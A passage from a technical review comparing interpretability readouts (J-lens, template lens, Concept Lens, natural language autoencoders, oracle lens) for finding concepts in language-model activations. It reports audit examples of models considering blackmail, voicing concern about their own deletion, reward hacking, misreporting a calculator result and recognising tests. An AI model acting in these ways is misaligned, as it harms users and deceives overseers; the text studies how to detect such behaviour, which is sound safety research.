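Let $x$ be the model's vector and $g(x)$ the probability that the model says $w$ next. The left side is the average effect of a small change in the vector on that probability, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. On the right, contexts count in proportion to how likely $w$ is, so:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)] = p(w)\,(\mu_w - \mu)$$

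The right side is therefore the template, apart from the scale and the small constant $\lambda$. It contains no derivatives, so it is as easy to calculate for "photosynthesis" as for "Mars".

The assumptions don't hold exactly, because a model's vectors aren't normally distributed and its next word also depends on earlier positions. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) derived the error that results from non-normal vectors, which is the gap between the averaged Jacobian and the best linear prediction of the model's later vectors. This gap is zero for normal distributions and otherwise depends on how the model's output varies with the non-normal part of the distribution. In Qwen3-8B, the estimated error was largest in early layers and shrank towards the output.

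A small independent test suggests that the resemblance is limited. *Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026), a pseudonymous project, built templates for Qwen3.6-27B and compared five of them, all for one-token words, with the corresponding J-lens directions. The median cosine similarity was 0.115, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between two random vectors of 5,120 numbers would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.014, so the two methods find related directions.

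### What the template lens can and can't do

The template lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the J-lens showed only "black" and "phot". It also made the *Swan Lake* swap work: when Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates, the composer's nationality changed from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked too. The template lens handled long names about as well as short ones. On one-token names, it was slightly worse than the J-lens at readouts and slightly better at swaps, but these results were reversed on another set of 50 prompts.

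ec75hash found the same pattern with 12 words and names. The template lens picked the right one in 100 per cent of new passages for one-token words and 92 per cent for four-token words. The J-lens had the word's first token in its top ten 92 per cent of the time for one-token words and never for four-token words. Only the trends are comparable, because the template lens had 12 options and the J-lens had 248,320. There were also only two four-token words, "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping".

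Gurnee and colleagues list several faults in the template lens. It sometimes names the answer in early layers, skipping the steps towards it, because it learns to predict the output, as the tuned lens does. If the model's vectors were normally distributed, Stein's lemma would make the J-lens behave in much the same way. Early layers are also where Yan and colleagues found the largest error.

The template lens is also unreliable at the last layer, where reading the next word should be easy. When the model's next word was on the list, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67 per cent of the time. A few words also ranked high in many unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues deleted these words, which they admit is not a principled solution.

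A less obvious weakness is that the passages have to make the model predict the word their writer intended, and they may not. ec75hash later made templates for 175 words, many of them about deception. For 13 words, including "scheming" and "duplicity", Qwen rarely ranked the word among its 50 most likely continuations. The templates for these words were therefore averages over contexts in which the model predicted something else, and they responded erratically. Removing the bad passages and rebuilding the templates reduced accuracy, apparently because too few passages were left. Words with two meanings were also a problem. For example, the template for "bluff" responded to "cliff".

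The list can include phrases, but someone has to think of each one in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, has a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,731 entries, including "ice cream" and "what this means". Researchers could use it to check whether the Chinese phrases that appear when this model reads ambiguous text have an English equivalent.

### Concept Lens

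Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to avoid a fixed list. It uses an existing lens to suggest how a concept's name might begin, then has the model itself complete the name.

At each layer, the method selects up to 60 possible first tokens from the 100 that the J-lens ranks highest. It then gives the model the original prompt, tells the model that it will think of a concept, and supplies one of these tokens as the start of the concept's name. From "black", the model might produce "black hole" or "black coffee". Names can have up to four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

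To get a direction for each candidate, the method puts it into a fixed text, the carrier prompt. This asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The method records the model's vectors during the sentence about Paris. That sentence is the same every time, so any differences in the vectors must come from the concept. For a candidate $C$, the direction is a weighted average:

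$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the vector at position $t$ of the sentence, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector at that position for 300 one-token words. The weights $\alpha_t$ are larger at positions where the vectors for those words matched their J-lens directions more closely. Word order now matters, because the model produces different vectors for "black hole" and "hole black".

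These vectors come from one fairly late layer, such as layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. To compare a candidate with a vector from another layer $s$, the method looks for a vector at that layer that would have the same effect on the output. If $J_c$ is the J-lens matrix for the carrier layer and $J_s$ the one for layer $s$, it finds:

$$v_C^{(s)} = \arg\min_v \; \lVert J_s v - J_c v_C \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

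The last term stops the method from using very large vectors to reproduce effects that layer $s$ can barely produce. If $J_s$ stretches a direction by a factor $\sigma$, the method keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the effect. With $\lambda = 1$, it would keep 90 per cent where $\sigma$ is 3 and 20 per cent where $\sigma$ is 0.5.

Finally, the method compares each candidate with the vector $h$ that it is reading, after passing both through the J-lens matrix and the model's usual rescaling:

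$$\text{score}(C) \propto \cos\big(\text{norm}(J_s v_C^{(s)}),\; \text{norm}(J_s h)\big)$$

The readout scores every token in the vocabulary on the same scale, so "black hole" and "black" are ranked together. The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write "black hole".

Concept Lens can also use the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that calculates derivatives differently. The J-lens multiplies derivatives through all the later layers, and errors can build up, which may be why its readouts from early layers contain so many meaningless tokens. The R-lens treats some factors as constants, such as the number the model divides by when it rescales a vector. When the model multiplies two numbers, the R-lens gives each of them half the credit for the product. For 2 × 3 = 6, giving both numbers full credit would count the product twice and make 12. In one example from its developers,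 about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14.

### Checking the derived directions

Most phrases have no J-lens direction to compare with, so Gong and colleagues first put the pieces of their 500 split words, such as "air" + "port", into the carrier prompt. The resulting direction was closest to the original word's J-lens direction in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 66.8 per cent for the fragments' own directions.

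This large improvement makes sense if the model joins the pieces before it reaches the sentence about Paris. But the method's weights were set using other one-token words, so the test is easier than naming a rare phrase. The derived directions also differed from the J-lens ones. In a similar check with the R-lens on three models, the median cosine similarity was between 0.34 and 0.45, which was still enough to put the right token in the top ten of the whole vocabulary almost every time.

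Another test used 37 pairs of multi-token concepts that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A pair counted as a success if the vector from each concept's prompt favoured that concept over the other. The derived directions succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. Directions for the first token alone can't separate any of the pairs. Averaging all of a name's tokens worked for 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 for the derived directions, but for only 7 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. The derived directions therefore contain information about the rest of the name, though they still failed on 11 to 18 pairs.

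### Finding a concept and ranking it

For the main test, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 2,400 prompts like the one about the event horizon. Each describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. The concepts have two to four tokens in every model's tokenizer, and nearly two thirds of them are phrases of more than one word. A readout succeeded if it ranked the concept in the top ten at any of the 26 to 52 middle layers. Even with that many layers, putting the entries in random order succeeded less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

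In the table, "found" is the percentage of prompts for which the concept was among the candidates, and "top ten" is the percentage for which it also ranked in the top ten.

| Model | J-lens version: found | Top ten | R-lens version: found | Top ten | Template lens: found | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 25.7 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
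| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 55.7 | 25.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| Average | 43.5 | 36.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 | 25.7 | 21.7 |

Most failures occurred because the concept was never a candidate. Dividing the averages shows that concepts on the list reached the top ten 84 per cent of the time for both the J-lens version and the template lens, and 88 per cent for the R-lens version. The methods therefore differ mainly in which concepts they consider. These percentages are not perfectly comparable, because each method found different concepts, and the ones on the template lens's list tend to be common.

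Gong and colleagues also tried adding the right concept to the candidates every time. Concept Lens then succeeded for 80 to 99 per cent of prompts and the template lens for 68 to 81 per cent. This suggests that Concept Lens is better at ranking too, but besides the ordinary tokens, it only had to rank the concept against at most 25 other candidates, compared with about 38,400 for the template lens.

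When the right concept was always available, the R-lens version beat the J-lens version in two models and lost to it in the other three. Its advantage in the full test must therefore come largely from suggesting better first tokens.

Success also depends heavily on reading many layers. Reading only layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B gave success rates of 1.1 per cent with the J-lens and 2.8 per cent with the R-lens. That layer is an unfavourable choice because it comes just before the ones where first tokens are easiest to read, but someone who reads any single layer still shouldn't expect results like those in the table.

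### Reading the vector or guessing from the text

Concept Lens shows the model the original prompt when generating candidates. The method may therefore find concepts that a reader could infer from the text, whether or not the vector contains them.

The list of candidates depends heavily on the text. When Gong and colleagues gave the models the prompt without any first token, the models still proposed the right concept for 43 to 71 per cent of prompts. Adding first tokens from the R-lens helped four of the models but reduced the rate for Qwen3.6-27B from 62 to 43 per cent. A concept's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that the vector contains it.

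The ranking depends much more clearly on the vector. The researchers took pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of different concepts, kept all the candidates and their directions fixed, and used the vector from the wrong prompt. The concept's success rate fell from 60–87 per cent to 1–10 per cent. With the right vector, the method ranked the prompt's own concept above its partner's in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. This test covered only the 98 to 204 pairs per model in which both concepts were already on their lists, but the effect is clear within those pairs.

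That still doesn't mean the vector adds much to what the text already gives away. Gong and colleagues compared their R-lens scores with a simple alternative that ranks candidates by how probable the model finds them as text. For concepts that the model had proposed unaided, these were the top-ten rates:

| Model | Concept Lens score | Probability as text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 70.6% |
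| Gemma-3-12B | 86.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0% | 88.1% |

Concept Lens's advantage was less than four points in three of the five models, even though it could use its best layer and the alternative had only one attempt. A capable model can work out the hidden concept in prompts like these by reading the text, so they are a poor test of whether a readout has found something that can't be inferred from the text.

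Concept Lens is more interesting when similar outputs conceal different states. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and favoured "youngest person" for the other. No single token could express the contradiction as precisely. When the same phrase appeared in a sarcastic context and a sincere one, "humour or irony" ranked third in the first and 4,930th in the second. But these are chosen examples, and nobody knows how often Concept Lens would produce such a phrase by mistake.

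### Swapping whole concepts

Gong and colleagues also used the derived directions in swap tests. They removed the original concept's direction from the last 12 positions of the prompt and added its partner's direction at the last few. They set the strength of the addition from the partner's own prompt, so they couldn't adjust it to get better results. They counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer entered the model's ten most likely answers and the original answer dropped out, which is a lower standard than changing the answer the model gives.

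| Model | J-lens version | R-lens version | Template lens | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 43.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2% | 42.0% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9% | 43.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7% | 18.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0% | 59.4% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

The directions clearly affect the answers in the expected way, though more than half of the swaps failed in four of the five models. Adding the partner's direction without removing the original one brought the partner's answer into the top ten nearly as often as a full swap. This shows that the model can use the new direction, but adding it would work even if the model had never used the original concept. Removing the original direction is more informative about whether the model used that concept. When it was removed and nothing was added, the original answer stayed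 in the top ten for only 30 to 43 per cent of prompts in the J-lens version, compared with 90 to 97 per cent when a random direction was added.

### Why the results for the template lens differ

The template lens performs very well in Gurnee and colleagues' tests and poorly in Gong and colleagues' tests. For readouts, most of the difference comes from the word list. The lens can't name a word without a template for it, so Gurnee and colleagues must have had templates for nearly all of their test concepts. Gong and colleagues rebuilt the lens with their own list, taken from a dictionary database, and counted every missing concept as a failure. Their list had 38,400 entries but covered only 25.7 per cent of their test concepts. A list of 12,800 entries, about the original size, would have covered 10.8 per cent. When a concept was on the list, the lens succeeded 77 to 91 per cent of the time.

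The two results apply to different tasks. An auditor looking for signs of blackmail can make a template for "blackmail" and expect it to work reasonably well, but one who doesn't know what to look for depends on the right phrase already being on the list.

The two studies also used different models and prompts. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gong and colleagues used open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and their prompts often involved less common concepts.

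The swap results are harder to reconcile. In Gurnee and colleagues' test, template swaps worked about as well for long names as for short ones, but fewer than 10 per cent of Gong and colleagues' swaps were clean in any model. Whitening may partly explain the low rate. In the earlier example with two numbers, the template for "blackmail" pointed almost entirely along the second number, although most of the difference was in the first. Such a direction is good for detecting a word, but adding or removing it changes little of what distinguishes the word's vectors. Whitening can't be the whole explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues also swapped whitened templates. They used a different rule for the strength of the swap, and the open models may also respond differently.

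ec75hash got a mixed result by adding the difference between the two averages, without whitening. Moving from Tchaikovsky to Beethoven changed the composer's birthplace from Russia to Germany in some settings. The opposite change made the model mention *The Nutcracker* but didn't change the answer. Running the swap tests with and without whitening on the same model would show how much it matters.

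### What the methods cost

Gong and colleagues measured the cost of both methods on Qwen3.6-27B, using A100 GPUs. The figures leave out fitting the J-lens itself.

| | Concept Lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time to prepare | 0.05 to 0.1 hours | 20 to 30 hours |
| Payments for writing passages | None | $1,500 to $2,000 |
| Storage | 5 GiB | 43 GiB |
| Typical time per prompt | 4.4 seconds | 0.56 seconds |

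The oracle lens, which writes its own phrases, would take an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 GPU hours to prepare for a single layer.

Concept Lens is slower to use because it has to propose candidates and derive their directions for every prompt. If each readout uses one GPU, the template lens makes up for its longer preparation after about 19,000 to 28,000 readouts. A researcher studying a few hundred prompts won't need that many, but someone reading every token of 1,000-token conversations would reach that number after 20 to 30 conversations. Concept Lens might save some time in the second case by sharing work between positions.

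Fitting templates also takes much less compute when the list is short. ec75hash fitted the templates for 175 words in about 13 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to write the passages.

### When the model may not use the implied concept

All of these success rates depend on the assumption that the model represents the concept the prompt implies, but it might not. The description in the black hole prompt is close to a dictionary definition of "event horizon", so a model could produce the answer without first representing a black hole. In that case, a correct readout would not name a black hole, and the test would count it as a failure.

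The wording of the question seems to affect the success rate. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of their prompts in three ways, for instance as a direct question, and always asked for only the answer. They kept the descriptions, concepts and answers the same. With the J-lens version, the success rate was between 31 and 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and between 43 and 56 per cent in Gemma-3-12B, depending on the wording. In Qwen3-14B it was never above 4.2 per cent, although it had been 31.5 per cent on the full set of original prompts. Gong and colleagues suggest that this model may not consistently form the intermediate concept when the question takes these forms, but the J-lens might also have failed to show it.

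The deletion results give a rough estimate of how often the concept was present. Removing its direction pushed the original answer out of the top ten for 57 to 70 per cent of the original prompts, so the models probably relied on something along that direction in more than half of them. The J-lens version of Concept Lens named the concept in only 23 to 47 per cent, so it probably misses many concepts that the models use. The deletion estimate is probably somewhat high, because a direction for "black hole" may also carry more general information about astronomy, and removing that could displace the answer too.

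## Do free-text descriptions remove the vocabulary problem?

Free text can describe any concept that language has words for, so it removes the problem of missing labels. But a language model writes the description, and it can write something plausible that has no basis in the vector. When researchers compared such descriptions with the text that the model under study was reading, most of the specific details were wrong.

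### Asking a model about its own vector

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no extra training. Researchers have used Patchscopes to test whether models join tokens into words, and they can also use it to ask open questions about a vector. They write a question about "x" and put the vector in the place of "x". The model doesn't see the original text while answering, so a correct answer must come from the vector or from the model's general knowledge. SelfIE works in much the same way.

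A model's general knowledge can override the information in the vector. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models sentences about things in unusual colours, such as purple broccoli. They then copied the vector for "broccoli" into a question, in place of "x", that asked whether the colour of x was green or purple. The models often answered "green", the colour that usually goes with broccoli in text. Faithfulness, the rate at which the answer matched the original sentence, was on average 18.84 per cent lower for items like this than for items where the model had no strong prior association. The drop ranged from 11.84 to 28.47 per cent across the models.

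On the items with a strong expectation, the models chose the right colour from two options only 23 to 48 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they had to complete a sentence instead, they were right 5 to 18 per cent of the time. This is worrying for free-text methods, which rarely offer the model a short list of answers.

The researchers also proposed a correction. They ask the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of x, which shows what the model would answer without the vector. They then combine the two sets of token scores:

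$$\text{corrected} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{vector}} - \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{word}}$$

Suppose "green" scores 3 with the vector and 4 with the word alone, while "purple" scores 2 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, "green" gets 6 − 4 = 2 and "purple" gets 4 − 0 = 4, so the answer changes to "purple". The correction raised accuracy on colours to between 49 and 73 per cent. But the unusual answer was always correct in these tests, so pushing the model away from its usual answer would help regardless of what the vector contained. A fairer test would include cases where the usual answer is correct, such as green broccoli.

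A correct description might also tell researchers nothing they couldn't get from the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked two models factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| What the answering model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
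|---|---|---|
| One vector, through Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Vectors for the whole text, after training to read them | 64% | 61% |
| The text, with no vectors | 64% | 68% |

A good score on questions like these is therefore no evidence that a method reads anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues tested cases in which the describing model had learned facts that the model under study had not. The describing model often used those facts in its answers, so an auditor would wrongly attribute them to the model under study.

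### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method meant to make the description depend on the vector. A natural language autoencoder has two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of a vector, and the reconstructor predicts the vector from that description alone.

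Training has two stages. Claude Opus 4.5 first reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be representing at the end of each one, and both copies learn from these guesses. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original vector $h$, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

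$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the vectors. A score of 0 means the rebuilt vectors are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they match the originals exactly. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

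The descriptions have been useful in practice. They suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 took the user who mentioned vodka for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

They also tested whether the descriptions relate to anything the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match. They rebuilt a vector from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's own vector. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

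### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The reconstructor can rebuild a vector from a false description. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever a text was about Lyon. The reconstructor could learn to rebuild the vector for Lyon from "Paris", even though the description would be false every time. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a vector while describing it wrongly.

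*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, they explained 70 and 68 per cent of the variance respectively, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were implausible given the text. Even for the ordinary autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

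One likely reason is that Claude's false guesses still quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67 per cent of the variance, so the other paragraphs could contain almost anything. In another experiment, the researchers ended every guess with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning soon removed it, since a sentence that is the same for every vector doesn't help rebuild any of them. The training evidently removes useless claims much more reliably than false ones.

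Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. But a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. In one example, the text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone called Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving a person's real name, but offered three wrong names.

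These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because an accurate description of something the model inferred counts as unsupported if the text doesn't state it. That can't explain the invented names, though. Results also vary between models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was right about themes roughly 64 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in all three models they trained on.

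In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims the reconstructor uses by changing one claim at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder, only about 2 per cent made a detectable difference when changed. The true figure is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28 per cent of the time.

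Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two models developed private codes like the "Paris" example, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders and found little sign of them, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But those checks would miss a code made of false facts, because a false mention of "Paris" would survive both paraphrasing and translation.

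Researchers have had some success in reducing false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which another model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by claiming less, which brings back the problem of omission.

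The same study gives the best evidence that descriptions can add something to the text. Qwen3-8B predicted when a book was written, a blogger's age and an essay writer's native language. It did better with descriptions of its own vectors than with the text itself for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The vectors apparently held information that the model couldn't produce when asked directly. With more training, performance on the books improved at first and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving.

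### The oracle lens

The oracle lens, which also comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, limits what a description can do. It builds on the template lens, which derives a direction for each word or phrase on a fixed list. The researchers first train a reconstructor to predict the template direction for any phrase, using phrases from the assistant's own replies. They then freeze the reconstructor and use reinforcement learning to train another model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given vector. The oracle's reward depends on how closely a weighted sum of the phrases' directions matches that vector:

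$$h \approx \sum_k a_k\, R(p_k), \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

Here $R(p_k)$ is the reconstructor's direction for phrase $p_k$ and $a_k$ is its weight. To read a new vector, the researchers sample several phrases from the oracle, look up their directions and calculate the best weights. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the only phrase has the direction (1, 0). The best weight is 3, which leaves (0, 4) unexplained, so the phrase accounts for 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the vector's squared length. A phrase with the direction (0, −1) would get a weight of zero, because weights can't be negative.

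In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained 31 per cent of the variance on average, after whitening. *Oracle Lens*, by the pseudonymous agu18dec, describes an open version for Qwen3.6-27B that explained about 18 per cent with eight phrases. The ceiling for the phrases it learned from was 48 per cent, so there were better phrases than the ones the oracle found.

The phrases can be much more informative than single tokens. In one conversation, a user had mentioned taking a dangerous amount of acetaminophen (paracetamol). At the first word of the user's next request, the oracle's four-token phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "and that's dangerous!". In the blackmail test, where the J-lens showed only "black", the oracle's phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". A phrase can express who would do what to whom, whereas a list with "black", "affair"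 and "executive" could fit either an assistant that is considering blackmail or one that wants to prevent it.

At most positions the oracle produced likely continuations of the text, but at punctuation and line breaks it often produced comments on the situation. In the same test, one of its phrases at the timestamp of an email announcing that the assistant would be wiped was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model continued the text from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The first-person wording may come partly from the reconstructor's training on assistant replies.

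Because the reconstructor is frozen, it can't learn a private code together with the oracle. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this is why the oracle lens confabulates less than natural language autoencoders, but they don't report testing this. A wrong phrase could still score well if its direction is close to the right one.

### Token lists and free text in an audit

The AI agent found no early Russian tokens in the vodka conversation during a wider comparison by Gurnee and colleagues. It assessed eighteen claims about six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, using either token lists from the J-lens or descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. A separate model scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

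On four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well with token lists as with descriptions, and slightly better across the four combined. These transcripts show the model recognizing a test, planning a rhyme, misreporting a calculator's result and repeatedly writing an answer it had worked out to be wrong. In each, a few words such as "fake" or "rabbit" may be enough to identify the relevant concept.

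Token lists did worse on the other two transcripts. In the reward-hacking transcript, the model had seen a rule that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for a random odd number. One claim was about whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called "suggestive but far from conclusive". Token lists averaged 4.5 on this transcript, and descriptions averaged 10.0. For the conversation about vodka, the scores were 6.0 and 9.9.

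The comparison favours the autoencoder, because the researchers took the correct answers from the paper that introduced it. If the autoencoder's descriptions were wrong about a claim, an agent would get full marks for repeating the error and lose points for rejecting it. The score of 10.0 therefore mainly shows that a second reading of the descriptions agrees with the first.

Independent evidence supports some of the answers. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the user's message with "champagne", so the word "vodka" can't have been the only cue. In the reward-hacking case, they edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steering with the resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often. But neither result confirms that the model suspected a test. The agent may have been right to be cautious about "reward" and "contestant".

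The J-lens was also limited to a single layer, to match the autoencoder, although the agent's instructions for using it were to trust ideas more when they appeared at several layers. Six transcripts are too few to estimate reliably how the two methods differ in general.

### Omission against invention

A fixed vocabulary leaves concepts out, and free text can add concepts that aren't there. Which error matters more depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a concept is present in 10 per cent of vectors, and the two kinds of readout have the following invented rates:

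| | Token list | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Names the concept when it is present | 30% | 90% |
| Names the concept when it is absent | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that the concept is present if named | 40% | 25% |
| Chance that the concept is present if not named | 8% | 2% |

At these rates, free text is better for ruling a concept out, while the token list gives stronger evidence when it names the concept. An auditor could use descriptions to find candidate concepts and then check each one by another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, which were more often true. Recurrence is weaker evidence if the verbalizer tends to repeat the same mistake.

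Free-text descriptions can also miss things because generating them takes a lot of compute. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each vector, which makes it impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. So to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, the researchers sampled 50 positions from each transcript. On the blackmail test, this found fewer cases of recognition than the model had openly stated in its replies.

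## Are words the right units at all?

Token lists, phrases and free-text descriptions all put a model's state into words, so they can show only the part that language can express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates that typically 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's vector lies along the directions of a few tokens, yet the model seems to rely on that small part when it names the concept.

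### How much of a concept lies in token directions

To get a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to "Tell me about" it. They took the vector just before the model's reply and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then looked for the combination of up to 16 J-lens directions that came closest to the result, using only positive amounts:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i\, v_{w_i} + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

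Here $c$ is the concept vector, $v_{w_i}$ is the direction for token $w_i$, and $r$ is the remainder. The sum made up a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder made up the rest.

The researchers then ran two swap tests with each part separately. In the first, the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. The second test used two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", where the model has to think of a spider without naming it. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to fit the new concept. For these questions, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied the same hidden concept. They allowed 25 token directions, which accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

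| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens direction for the word | 88% | 60% |
| Token part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's token directions held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

They also told the model that it might have an implanted thought, added one of the two parts to its vectors, and asked what it noticed. The token part worked nearly as well as a J-lens direction. The remainder produced few correct reports, even when added at several times the strength.

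The naming results follow partly from the method. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model outputs, and a model can hardly output "rugby" without moving along the direction for the token "rugby" at some layer. Holding that direction fixed would block the answer regardless of which unit the model had used earlier. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never has to output "spider". On those questions, the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and most of that effect passed through the token directions.

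The researchers also rescaled all the changes to the same size. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the token part, since $\sqrt{93.5/6.5} \approx 3.8$. So the experiments show that the token part has more effect per unit of length, which is a weaker claim than saying it produces most of an ordinary vector's effect.

The 93 per cent does not measure how much of a concept words cannot express either, because it depends on the limit of 16 token directions. A model has more tokens than its vectors have numbers, so without that limit, a combination of token directions, with negative amounts allowed, could usually reproduce any vector exactly. The remainder may also include concepts whose names take several tokens.

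Some of what a model represents affects its behaviour without passing through the word for it. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in both cases, so the readout alone couldn't show which behaviour depended on that direction.

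Another experiment separated a word from the property it names. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. They also used a probe for Python code, with the token directions removed. The instruction barely changed the probe's output, although real Python code changed it a lot. The model therefore has at least two representations connected with Python, and the word is a good label for only one of them.

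### Features learned without a vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder learns its set of features, called a dictionary, by reconstructing the model's vectors, so it doesn't start from words. Researchers name the features afterwards, often by reading texts that activate them. A feature can therefore represent something nobody would have thought to list.

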